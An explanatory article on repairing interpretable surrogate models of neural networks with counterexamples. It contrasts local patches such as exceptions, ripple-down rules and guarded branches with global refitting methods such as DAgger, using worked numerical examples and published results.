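# Local patching versus global refitting when a surrogate model is corrected with counterexamples

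## Surrogates, counterexamples and the two ways to repair a disagreement

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, usually a trained neural network whose behaviour nobody can read off from its parameters. A person can read the surrogate, which is a model such as a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input), a list of if-then rules, or a linear model that adds up weighted features. Analysts use surrogates to explain a network, look for faults in it, and sometimes check properties that they cannot check on the network itself.

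All of these uses depend on the surrogate giving the same outputs as the original network. When an analyst finds an input on which the two differ, they can correct the surrogate either by adding an exception that covers the input or by refitting the whole surrogate on data that now include it.

### Fitting a surrogate to a network's outputs

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that each input is labelled with the original network's output instead of the true answer, which often takes human labour to obtain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the network a "teacher" and points out that existing algorithms for optimal trees and rule lists work directly once the teacher's outputs replace the true labels.

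Labeling an input therefore takes one query, meaning one run of the network, and the input can be one that nobody has observed. Craven and Shavlik used this in TREPAN, an early extraction method described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining examples and the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a given node and labels them by querying the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each question.

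Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a similar method, drawing the new inputs from a distribution estimated from the training data. The models they approximated with trees included random forests, small neural networks and control policies. On every problem they tried, their trees matched the original model more closely than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that doesn't make the extra queries.

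Even when labels are easy to get, the analyst must still choose where to query. A surrogate can fit well on the distribution the analyst picked for generating inputs and badly elsewhere.

### Typical fidelity, and what a high average hides

Typical inputs are inputs drawn from the distribution on which people mean to use the surrogate. Typical fidelity is the share of these inputs on which the surrogate and the original network agree. In practice, researchers estimate it on a held-out test set. For TREPAN trees with at most 15 internal nodes, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelities from 85.7% on a DNA promoter task to 95.9% on congressional voting records.

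A surrogate is compared with the network, not with the truth. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. In correcting a surrogate, we therefore treat the network's output as the right label even where the network is wrong.

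For example, suppose the input is a single number x, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The original network outputs 1 when x is at least 0.5 or lies from 0.10 up to 0.12, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate has a single threshold at 0.5, and outputs 1 when x is at or above it and 0 otherwise. The two disagree only on the short interval, which holds 2% of the inputs, so typical fidelity is 98%.

Despite that figure, the surrogate is wrong on every input inside the interval. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) expresses overall error as the sum, over regions, of each region's share of the inputs times the error inside it. Here that is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0%, or 2%. Even a 100% error rate in a region with a small share adds little to the total. Burger tested logistic surrogates, each fitted around one input of a small neural network. The zone closest to that input received only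 4.3% of the evaluation samples, and the mean squared disagreement there was 0.109, about twice the overall figure of 0.054.

Disagreements also tend to cluster. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to the neural policies of simulated drones and reached 97.9% fidelity with teams of five. Of the remaining disagreements, 68% fell in crowded states, where a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range. Only 7% fell in states close to a collision, and when they simulated the original networks, the safety figures they checked were within 0.6 percentage points of those computed from the trees. The fidelity figure alone could not have guaranteed such a small difference. Their worst-case bound adds the disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps in an episode, giving 200 × 0.021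 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Decision trees that were not trained to imitate a network show the same gap between average performance and rare failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked decision-tree policies trained directly by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. None of the policies with near-maximal average return passed formal verification for the full 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. A high average return was therefore a poor guide to whether a policy would pass, although a failed check may be a false alarm because the verifier overestimates the set of states a policy can reach.

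Formal guarantees on fidelity have the same limitation. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents a method, applied to BERT-based language models, for extracting trees with a guarantee that, with high probability, the disagreement rate is below a chosen level. The one-threshold surrogate above would satisfy this guarantee with the level set at 3%. The guarantee holds under the distribution that generated the training inputs, and no longer applies if the inputs change. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, the fit of Eshbaugh's linear surrogate to the network (measured by R², where 1 is perfect) was about 0.65 on the middle 80% of incomes and 0.289 on the lowest tenth.

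One could instead require the surrogate to agree with the model on every input. This is possible in principle for tree ensembles. The combinatorial-optimization survey cites a method by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles an ensemble into one tree with identical outputs. But they also showed that deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. A matching tree may also be too big to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that surrogates with higher fidelity often grow more complex and less readable, while one simple surrogate for the whole input space may smooth away distinct regimes. Keeping the surrogate small therefore means accepting some disagreements, and requires a way to find the ones that matter.

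### The loop of search and repair

A counterexample is an input on which the surrogate and the original network disagree, labelled with the network's output. To correct a surrogate with counterexamples, the analyst fits it, searches for a counterexample, repairs the surrogate, and repeats the search and repair until a search finds no counterexample or the budget runs out.

The theoretical model of this loop goes back to Dana Angluin's work on "equivalence queries" in the 1980s. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) restates the model, in which a learner proposes a hypothesis and the environment either accepts it or returns an input on which it is wrong, with the correct label. The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the environment returns. Suppose exactly one of n points has the label 1, and the learner must always name a single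 point. A hostile environment can force n − 1 rounds by always returning the point that the learner has just wrongly named. If the environment picks at random among the points of disagreement, the expected number of rounds is a small constant, regardless of n.

For surrogates, someone has to search for counterexamples. The simplest method is to draw random inputs and compare outputs. This works well in the interval example, where the chance that 100 random inputs all miss the interval is 0.98 to the power 100, about 13%, and the chance that 500 all miss is negligible. Finding an interval a thousand times narrower would take 50,000 queries on average.

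*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) compares two ways of finding counterexamples, random sampling and a targeted search guided by the original network's internal states. The original networks were recurrent networks, which process strings in sequence. The surrogates were finite automata, machines with a limited number of states that read a string letter by letter and then accept or reject it. For networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, each method was given 400 seconds. On one of these networks, targeted search produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings, while random sampling reached only depth two and 87.12% agreement. On another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, random sampling found nothing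 beyond the example supplied at the start, while targeted search quickly found strings such as "25.net", which the network wrongly accepts.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists several other targeted methods, including differential testing, which looks for inputs on which two implementations of a program differ, and DeepXplore, which does the same for deep networks using access to their internals. The loop is also used without a surrogate. In network repair, as *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes it, a verifier finds an input on which a neural network violates its specification, an optimiser adjusts the network to remove the violation, and the two steps alternate.

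### Patching and refitting the interval example

Suppose the search returns x = 0.11. The network outputs 1 there and the surrogate outputs 0.

A local patch changes the surrogate's output only inside a stated set of inputs, the patch region. The narrowest patch covers only the counterexample, outputting 1 if x equals 0.11 and applying the old threshold otherwise. Typical fidelity stays at 98%, because a single point has zero probability under a uniform distribution. Patching the whole interval from 0.10 up to 0.12 raises fidelity to 100%. The analyst has to find the edges of that interval with further queries, because the counterexample is only one point inside it.

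Researchers working on other kinds of model have also tried to get more than one data point from each counterexample. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had language models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Some of the counterexamples were also patterns, each covering many strings on which the proposed expression failed in the same way. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a cruder method for neural controllers, which samples several points near each counterexample and adds them all to the training data to try to keep the network from overfitting to one point.

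A global refit means refitting the whole surrogate on the old data plus the counterexamples. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) gives a clear example, using a surrogate in place of a slow simulation of a physical system and its control software. When the surrogate predicts a failure that the simulation does not confirm, the method adds the new data to the old and rebuilds the surrogate with the same structure.

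In the interval example, refitting one threshold on 1,000 typical points plus x = 0.11 leaves the threshold at 0.5, so the surrogate still outputs 0 at x = 0.11. That threshold gets roughly 21 points wrong, because about 20 of the typical points also lie in the interval. Lowering it to about 0.10 would correct those points but get the roughly 380 points between 0.12 and 0.5 wrong. Adding many more counterexamples from the interval would eventually move the threshold, but the surrogate would then be wrong on more typical inputs.

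The obstacle is the surrogate's capacity, or how complex a function it can represent. One threshold cannot mark off an interval and also separate the two halves of the range. The patch avoids this limit by leaving the original family of models, since a threshold with an exception is no longer a one-threshold model. Braverman and colleagues give two reasons for staying inside the family: the model still takes little compute to run, and its parameters keep their meaning. The second reason is important for a surrogate because its purpose is to be read.

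### Four measures of a repair

Typical fidelity cannot tell the point patch from the refit, since both leave it at 98%. Judging a repair takes four quantities:

- typical fidelity;
- agreement on fresh counterexamples, which are disagreements of the old surrogate that the repair did not use;
- agreement on earlier counterexamples, which are those already used in this or a previous round;
- surrogate size, for example the number of leaves, rules or thresholds.

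| Repair after x = 0.11 | Typical fidelity | Fresh counterexamples | Earlier counterexample | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | wrong | one threshold |
| Patch for the point | 98% | 0% | right | one threshold, one point |
| Patch for the interval | 100% | 100% | right | one threshold, one interval |
| Refit of one threshold | 98% | 0% | wrong | one threshold |

New counterexamples show whether a repair has corrected the surrogate across a region or only at a single point. Earlier counterexamples also need to be rechecked, because a refitted surrogate can still fail on the inputs that prompted the refit. Liu and colleagues found that language models often returned expressions that contradicted examples the models had already been given, so they added an inner loop that tests each candidate against every counterexample collected so far and sends the failures back.

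Size matters because adding enough exceptions can fix almost any disagreement but leave a surrogate too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at depth 15. Increasing the depth to 20 raised that to about 4,200 and improved fidelity by 0.4 percentage points. Extra size does not always bring even that much improvement. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made their automata grow sharply without generalising well, so they always returned the shortest one available. On the email network the automaton still grew to 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

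## Local patches: adding an exception, a split or a guarded branch

A locally patched surrogate returns h(x) when x lies in the patch region R and s(x) otherwise, where s is the original surrogate and h gives the new output. Often h is a constant, such as "output 1", but it can also be a small model, such as a linear formula.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, use the same construction for classifiers in general. They propose contests in which outsiders look for a group of inputs on which a model does badly, then submit a description of the group and a better model for it. The organiser puts each accepted pair at the front of a list, so that inputs in the group go to the new model and the rest go to the old one. The contest labels are true outcomes, but the mathematics holds equally when an original network supplies them.

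### What a patch can cost

Outside R the old and the patched surrogate return the same output, so a patch can change typical fidelity only through inputs inside R. Let p be the probability that a typical input falls in R. Among those inputs, let e be the share on which the old surrogate disagreed with the original network, and e′ the share on which the patched surrogate disagrees. The change in typical disagreement is then

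p × (e′ − e).

Since e′ is at most 1 and e is at least 0, disagreement can rise by at most p. A patch that covers 1% of typical inputs therefore lowers typical fidelity by at most one percentage point, even if its output is wrong on all of them. For several patches, the total rise is at most the probability that a typical input falls in at least one of the patched regions.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that if a patch cuts the error by at least Δ inside a region with probability at least μ, overall error falls by at least μ × Δ. This also limits the number of patches. If a surrogate disagrees with the network on 2% of typical inputs, and every patch must lower that rate by at least half a percentage point, at most four patches are possible.

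An analyst can estimate p and e′ before accepting a patch by drawing typical inputs and querying the network only on those that fall in R, since the patch doesn't change the outputs for the rest. Globus-Harris and colleagues run a similar check on held-out data, because a contestant could otherwise pick out a group on which the new model does well by chance. The check is less reliable the more the held-out data differ from the inputs the surrogate receives in use. A region that holds 1% of inputs now may hold 20% when the surrogate is used elsewhere, and the possible damage grows in proportion.

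Suppose the surrogate has two possible outputs and is wrong on a fraction e of the typical inputs in a region R. A patch that reverses its output throughout R changes that fraction to 1 − e. The patch therefore helps only if e is greater than 1/2, and a single counterexample is weak evidence of that.

### How wide to draw the region

In the interval example, the one-threshold surrogate misses the interval from 0.10 up to 0.12, and the search has returned the counterexample x = 0.11. Each patch below outputs 1 throughout its region.

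| Patch region | Share of typical inputs | Typical fidelity afterwards | Share of the interval corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point 0.11 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Certified box, 0.1022 to 0.1178 | 1.6% | 99.6% | 78% |
| Guessed radius of 0.05, 0.06 to 0.16 | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| Whole leaf cell, everything below 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 100% |

A leaf cell is the set of inputs that reach the same leaf of a tree. The one-threshold surrogate is a tree with two leaves, so relabelling the leaf that contains 0.11 corrects the interval but mislabels the rest of the inputs below 0.5, which make up 48% of all inputs. The guessed radius does less harm but still lowers fidelity by six points, against a bound of ten.

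To find the certified box, the analyst uses a verifier to try to prove that the network outputs 1 everywhere within some distance of 0.11, and halves the distance after each failure. Starting from a distance of 1, the proof first succeeds after seven halvings, at a distance of about 0.0078. e′ is then zero inside the box, so the patch cannot reduce fidelity. But it leaves a small part of the interval uncorrected at each end, and it requires a verifier that can handle the original network.

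When no verifier can establish how far a correction should apply, one option is to guess a radius and adjust it as later errors appear. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) does this for language models. When the model gets an input wrong, GRACE stores the input's internal representation with a correction and a radius. Later inputs whose representations fall within the radius receive the same correction. If another error occurs nearby and has the same correct label, GRACE widens the radius. If the label differs, it shrinks the old region and adds a new one, giving each a radius of half the distance between their centres. A larger starting radius makes each correction reach further but disturbs more unrelated inputs.

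In a test on a question-answering model, 1,000 successive corrections lowered the model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on its original test questions from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE never changes the model's weights, so the whole loss must come from ordinary questions that fell inside the radius of some correction.

A neural network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, also divides its input space into cells, since it is linear on each of many small polytopes. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, repair such networks without a surrogate. They compute the polytope that contains a faulty input and add a small patch network, whose output corrects the error there and fades to zero just outside. They prove that the repair leaves outputs unchanged on polytopes that do not touch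 the repaired one, and that outputs on neighbouring polytopes still meet the specification if they did before.

This protects the rest of the network well, but the repair may cover very little of the input space. Fu and Li repaired a network for handwritten digits that started at 98.0% test accuracy. Repairing 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified test images raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the repaired images alone account for these gains, to the nearest tenth of a point. With 784 input dimensions, the polytopes seem to have contained almost no other test images. A cell can thus be far too wide, as in the one-threshold surrogate, or so small that it covers little beyond the repaired input.

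An analyst with many counterexamples can use them to learn the region where a patch should apply. *Towards Neural Network Patching* (2018) trains a classifier to predict where a neural network errs, and sends the inputs it flags to a separate patch network. If people are meant to read the surrogate, that classifier would have to be readable too. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) keeps regions readable by choosing them from a short menu of statements such as "for this part, within this range, lower the limit to this value". It proposes an exception only if the exception fixes sufficiently more of the available records than it breaks. With 30 records per organisation, accuracy was 96.6%, against 91.7% for the unpatched rule. The data were synthetic, and their hidden exceptions came from the same menu, so the right region was always among the options.

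### Ripple-down rules: an exception and the case behind it

In ripple-down rules, the oldest of these designs, a human expert chooses the region. Compton and Jansen developed the method in the late 1980s, after difficulties in maintaining Garvan ES1, an expert system that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates the method with a small example about animals.

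Suppose the system has seen a frog and a leopard. Its first rule concludes "frog" if the animal croaks. If that rule does not fire, a second rule concludes "leopard" if the animal has black spots. The next animal is a toad, which croaks and has black spots and short back legs, so the first rule fires and wrongly concludes "frog". The expert compares the toad with the stored frog, picks a feature that separates them, such as the short back legs, and adds an exception to the first rule: if the animal also has short back legs, conclude "toad".

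The patch region is the set of animals that croak and have short back legs. The system never tests the exception on the leopard, because the rule above it does not fire for leopards. The system also stores the toad with the new rule as its "cornerstone case". According to Compton and Jansen, quoted by Richards, every change to the rules triggers a check of all the cornerstone cases, to confirm that the change has not spoiled an earlier correction.

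*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) applies the method to choosing goals for agents. The initial rule gives the goal "none" in every case. This is wrong when the system encounters a buried person, so an exception sets the goal to "unbury" and stores a copy of the situation that prompted it.

Checking cornerstone cases is a weaker safeguard than measuring p, because it covers only the few, unusual inputs that have already caused trouble and leaves typical inputs unchecked. For example, a frog with short back legs would be misclassified as a toad without anyone noticing. Still, the method has worked on a large scale. *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales web page drawn from Compton's own site, reports that one pathology laboratory built more than 16,000 rules. Richards puts the time to add a rule in a commercial version at about one minute, even with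 thousands of rules already in place. Experts usually needed two or three rules to get a conclusion right.

Much of this success probably comes from the pathologists, who know why two cases differ. The original network gives the right label for the toad but no reason for it. To choose between black spots and short back legs as the reason, someone correcting a surrogate would have to make up a toad without spots and another with long legs, and query the network on both.

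### Guarded branches with a proof for each region

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) replaces the expert's judgement with a proof. The original models are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to control physical systems such as a pendulum or a car. The surrogates are short programs that compute the control action as a weighted sum of the system's state variables. Verifiers available at the time could not prove that the networks would keep such systems safe indefinitely, but they could check this for the programs.

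The method builds up a program in branches:

1. It picks a starting state from which no branch is yet provably safe.
2. It draws a box around that state, initially large enough to take in every permitted starting state.
3. It fits a linear program that imitates the network on simulated runs from inside the box, with a heavy penalty for reaching an unsafe state.
4. It looks for a proof that the program keeps the system safe from every starting state in the box. If it finds none, it halves the box and fits a new program.
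5. Once a proof succeeds, it stores the program together with the region that the proof covers, and returns to step 1 until the regions cover all starting states.

Zhu and colleagues call the state in step 1 a counterexample, although it shows that a safety proof is missing, not that the surrogate disagrees with the network.

The proof is a polynomial E in the state variables. E must be positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state in the box, and it must never increase as the system moves from one state to the next. A run that starts where E is at most zero can then never reach an unsafe state. The condition E ≤ 0 also defines the patch region and serves as the guard of the branch, "if E ≤ 0, use this program".

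The worked example is the Duffing oscillator, a system with position x and velocity y. The velocity changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where a is the controller's action. Runs start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and x and y must both stay between −5 and 5.

The method first samples the state x = −0.46, y = −0.36. After shrinking the box, it finds a safe program, a = 0.39x − 1.41y, whose guard is a polynomial of degree four. The polynomial is about −665 at the sampled state, which is well inside the region the proof covers. The proof does not cover the permitted start x = 2.249, y = 2, where the polynomial is about +1,129.

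From there the method fits a second program, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, which brakes harder at the new state: its action is −2.70, compared with −1.94 for the first program. The second program's guard polynomial is about −164 there. Neither program alone is provably safe from every permitted start, but the two guarded regions together cover them all. The finished surrogate uses the first program wherever the first guard holds and the second program where only the second guard holds, and it aborts anywhere else.

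The surrogate tests the guards in order, so a new branch applies only to states that no earlier guard covers and cannot change any action the surrogate already takes. Few systems needed many branches. Of 15 control problems, 11 required a single program, and the other four required two, three, four and four. The method may fail to finish, because the boxes can become arbitrarily small.

The proof establishes that the program's actions are safe, but a safe action may still differ from the network's. The method fits each program to imitate the network, but doesn't certify how closely the two agree inside the guard. Results from the pole-balancing problem suggest sizeable differences. The programs took an average of 1,913 steps to bring the system to rest, while the network took 681 with the program stepping in only to prevent unsafe moves. For a surrogate meant to explain the network, the verifier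 would instead have to certify that the outputs match, as in the box around 0.11.

### Splitting a rule when a new answer contradicts it

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, start with broad rules and narrow them only when a contradiction appears, without using an expert or a verifier. Their original model is a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which supervises a simulated warehouse robot. When an unexpected obstacle stops the robot, the language model must decide whether to plan a new route, wait, call a human or do something else. The surrogate is a decision tree that gradually takes over these decisions.

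Every two seconds the tree receives a report on the robot's situation, reduced to 13 features in a fixed order. The first three are whether the robot is already holding its position, how long it has been stopped, and what blocks its route. A new rule normally uses only these three. If no trusted rule covers a report, the tree passes it to the language model. If the model's answer matches the existing rule, the rule gains support; otherwise, the tree splits the rule at the first feature on which the old and new reports differ.

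For example, a rule might have the robot plan a new route whenever a static obstacle has stopped it for four seconds. Given a similar report, the language model then answers that the robot should call a human, because no route to the goal exists. The tree is split on the fourth feature, whether a route exists, so that the new answer applies only when there is no route.

The patch region is therefore the widest that separates the two reports, given the order of the features. This can easily be too wide, since a different feature further down the list may have caused the new answer. To limit the resulting errors, the tree uses a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in two separate episodes, and stops relying on a path after three contradictions.

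Ceder and colleagues ran 200 learning layouts in simulation and tested each finished tree on 100 unseen layouts without the language model. They compared three versions. The first only distilled the language model's answers into the tree. The second also recorded whether the robot made progress after each intervention and gave this record to the language model. The third also simulated each episode again without a given intervention to see whether the robot had needed it. A run counted as correct if the robot reached its goal, or called a human when there was no way through.

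| Version | Final rules | Right, of 200 learning layouts | Right, of 100 unseen layouts | Waits ordered while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 8 | 192 | 92 | 517 |
| With record, no replay | 15 | 194 | 92.7 | 505 |
| With record and replay | 30 | 198 | 94.7 | 351 |
| Hand-written rules, for comparison | – | 197 | 95 | 148 |

The figures for each of the three versions are averages over three runs. On the unseen layouts, the trees built with replay got 96, 92 and 96 right, so the worst of them did no better than distillation alone.

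Most of the excess waiting came from one early rule, which told the robot to wait whenever a moving obstacle was ahead. The rule looked good in the record of progress because the robot started moving again once pedestrians had walked on. It did harm when the obstacle had broken down and never moved, or when repeated waits used up the time allowed. The replay could detect this harm, and it retires a rule once ten of the rule's interventions have proved unnecessary or harmful and at most one has proved necessary. In all three runs, it retired the waiting rule at the sixth episode and never found that the robot had needed to wait.

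None of these figures measures typical fidelity. The waiting rule correctly reproduced the language model's answer, and the replay removed it because the answer was bad. Removing it makes sense for running a warehouse, but it makes the surrogate less faithful to the language model.

### Memorised cases and bad early rules

The objection that patching amounts to memorising cases is stronger when each patch covers few errors, and the number covered varies widely even within one method. In the tests by Hartvigsen and colleagues, a stored correction covered 7.30 errors on average in the question-answering model, 1.51 in a classifier of US Supreme Court documents, and 1.04 in a model whose false biographical sentences they were correcting. The last case is close to pure memorisation because every sentence needed its own replacement. By contrast, Ceder and colleagues' trees of about 30 rules came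 to answer 98% of all reports during learning. The trees' features already expressed the distinctions that mattered, so a region defined by those features covered many situations.

The more serious objection is that patching never revises a bad early rule. This applies to ripple-down rules, which in their pure form do not allow anyone to delete or edit a rule. In Richards's example, the rule that everything with black spots is a leopard was too broad from the start. The expert can cancel it with a "stopping rule", an exception that withdraws the conclusion without replacing it. A stopping rule without conditions disables the old rule completely, and the expert can then write a narrower one. This corrects the surrogate's behaviour, but the old rule stays in the tree, so the surrogate takes longer to read.

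Later patches can also spoil earlier ones. In the lists of Globus-Harris and colleagues, the newest patch takes precedence wherever regions overlap, so it can raise the error on a group that an earlier patch had corrected. After each change, their method therefore checks whether any previous version of the model did better on one of the earlier groups and, if so, returns that group to that version. This preserves every past correction to within a small tolerance, and the number of accepted changes stays within a fixed limit.

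Retirement thus answers the objection in principle, but the same rule can come back. Ceder and colleagues tested this separately, starting each run with an empty tree and driving the same layout six times in a row. In nine runs, three on each of three layouts with gates, the tree acquired a rule of waiting behind pedestrians until time ran out. Replay retired the rule in eight of the nine runs. In two runs, the language model was queried about the same situation on the next visit and added the same rule again, even though its instructions included the record of the retirement.

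A surrogate of a fixed network would face this problem more often. The network always gives a counterexample the same label, so an analyst who retires a patch and queries the counterexample again will build the same patch unless they choose the region differently. If the label was right and the patch still lowered typical fidelity, the region was too wide. Retiring the patch helps only if the replacement covers a narrower region, and the analyst can use the inputs that the old patch got wrong to help define that region.

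## Global refitting on the enlarged dataset

In a global refit, the analyst adds the new counterexamples to the data after each search and reruns the same fitting algorithm. How far each correction spreads depends on the algorithm, not on a patch region chosen by the analyst.

### How one counterexample can correct many errors

Refitting did not improve the one-threshold surrogate, which could not mark off an interval. Suppose instead that the analyst fits a surrogate tree with up to four leaves to 20 typical inputs, evenly spaced from 0.025 to 0.975. None of them lies between 0.10 and 0.12, so the tree uses only the threshold at 0.5. The search then finds a counterexample at x = 0.11. Refitting on all 21 points adds thresholds at 0.0925 and 0.1175, each halfway between 0.11 and the nearest typical input on that side. The tree now outputs 1 between them, which corrects seven eighths of the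 interval and raises typical fidelity from 98% to 99%.

The neighbouring typical inputs set the width of the correction, so nobody had to guess a radius or run a verifier. The main argument for refitting is that when many disagreements have one cause and the surrogate can express it, a few labelled examples can correct them all.

A refit can also replace a bad early split, because it chooses every split again. Ripple-down rules and the tree built by Ceder and colleagues keep their first split even if another would separate the cases better.

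### DAgger: collecting the states that the imitator reaches

The standard algorithm of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed it for imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010). When a surrogate imitates a neural control policy, the original network is the expert.

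Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier because each action affects the next input. An imitator trained only on the expert's runs may make a mistake and reach a state that the expert never visited, where it has no data on what to do. If it errs with probability ε on the expert's states and a run lasts T steps, its expected extra loss can grow as T²ε, because in the worst case a single mistake spoils every later step. With ε at 1% and T at 100, that is 100, the same as failing at every step. If ε is instead the imitator's error rate on the states it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the same figures give an extra loss of at most 1.

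DAgger therefore collects data where the imitator goes:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit an imitator to them.
2. Run the imitator, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these states to all the data collected so far, and fit a new imitator to the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the imitator that does best on validation.

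Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning algorithm as the expert and four linear classifiers, one for each button, as the imitator. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. Imitators trained on its runs often got stuck against obstacles, and more expert runs did not help because none of them contained that situation. DAgger added the states in which Mario was stuck, labelled with the expert's way out, and later imitators learned to get free on randomly generated stages. In a racing game, a linear controller trained on a human's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it was given, but it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger.

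DAgger keeps the earlier data so that a new imitator still has to do well on the states that previous ones reached. Ross and colleagues compared it with a related method, SEARN, set to replace the whole policy each round with one trained on that round's data. This version was unstable on Mario but did about as well as DAgger at recognising handwritten words, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of the next input.

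Keeping all the collected data can also fill the dataset with near-copies of one failure. Early Mario imitators spent much of their time stuck in the same place. A version in which the expert sometimes took over during data collection got slightly further, with an average distance of 3,030 per stage compared with 2,980, and Ross and colleagues suspect that this repetition explains the difference.

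A counterexample loop adds only inputs on which the surrogate disagrees with its target, whereas DAgger adds every state the imitator visits, including those on which it already agrees with the expert. DAgger's new data therefore resemble the inputs the imitator will receive in use.

### What the guarantee assumes, and why greedy trees fall outside it

DAgger's guarantee compares the imitators with the best single policy that the analyst could have picked in hindsight. Let ε_N be that policy's average loss on the states collected over N rounds. A fitting method is "no-regret" if the average loss of the successive imitators, each measured on the states of its own round, exceeds ε_N by at most some amount γ_N that shrinks to zero as N grows. The best imitator in the sequence cannot be worse than the average one, so its loss on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. (Letting the expert take over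 during collection adds a further term, which also shrinks.)

Refitting on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction as the parameters change and has a single lowest point. Ridge regression, which Ross and colleagues used for the racing game, has such a loss. Even then, the guarantee covers only the best imitator in the sequence, which may not be the last. It is also of little use when no surrogate of the permitted capacity fits all the collected data, because ε_N is then large.

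Decision trees do not meet the convexity condition, because replacing the feature at a node is a discrete change. Ordinary tree fitting also does not reliably find the best tree for the data. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, notes that finding it is computationally intractable in general. CART is a greedy algorithm that picks the split that most improves the data-fitting score at the current node, then moves on to the two child nodes without revisiting that choice.

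Greedy fitting can miss a small tree that matches the network on every input. Suppose the network outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves can represent this function exactly. But splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly mixed, so neither split improves the score, and an algorithm that requires an improvement stops at the root.

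Finding the best tree each time would not restore the guarantee either. If two candidate trees do equally well on the old data, and exactly one of them is right on each counterexample, the refit keeps switching between them because the search always returns an input that the current tree gets wrong. The current tree is wrong on every new counterexample, while either tree, kept throughout, would have been wrong on only about half. This gap does not shrink with more rounds. With a strongly convex loss, by contrast, each refit would move the parameters less than the one before.

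People still use DAgger with decision trees. VIPER, for example, adapts it to them and also reweights the states. More recently, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to distil an agent's policy into a decision tree, aggregating states from runs of both the agent and the tree. To explain an action, the system converts the current state's path through the tree into text, and a language model writes an explanation from it. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, a path containing only tests about unexplored rooms suggests that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble it can see.

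Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on agents with hand-written policies, so their results are little evidence of typical fidelity. In one set of 20 ambiguous situations, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly 90% of the time when given the tree path, and 5% when given samples of raw behaviour. In another set, where the agent followed a different strategy towards a short-term goal, GPT-4 was correct 40% of the time with the tree path and 75% with the raw samples.

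An explanation read from a decision tree depends on the tree's tests as well as the action it outputs, so a refit that changes the tests changes the explanation even when the action stays the same.

### A small change in the data can produce a different tree

Suppose an algorithm is choosing between two features for the top question of a tree. On 1,000 points, splitting on feature A leaves 100 points on the wrong side and splitting on feature B leaves 102, so the algorithm chooses A. Adding three counterexamples (0.3% of the enlarged dataset), all on the wrong side for A and the right side for B, changes the counts to 103 and 102. The algorithm now puts B on top and has to choose every question below it from differently divided data.

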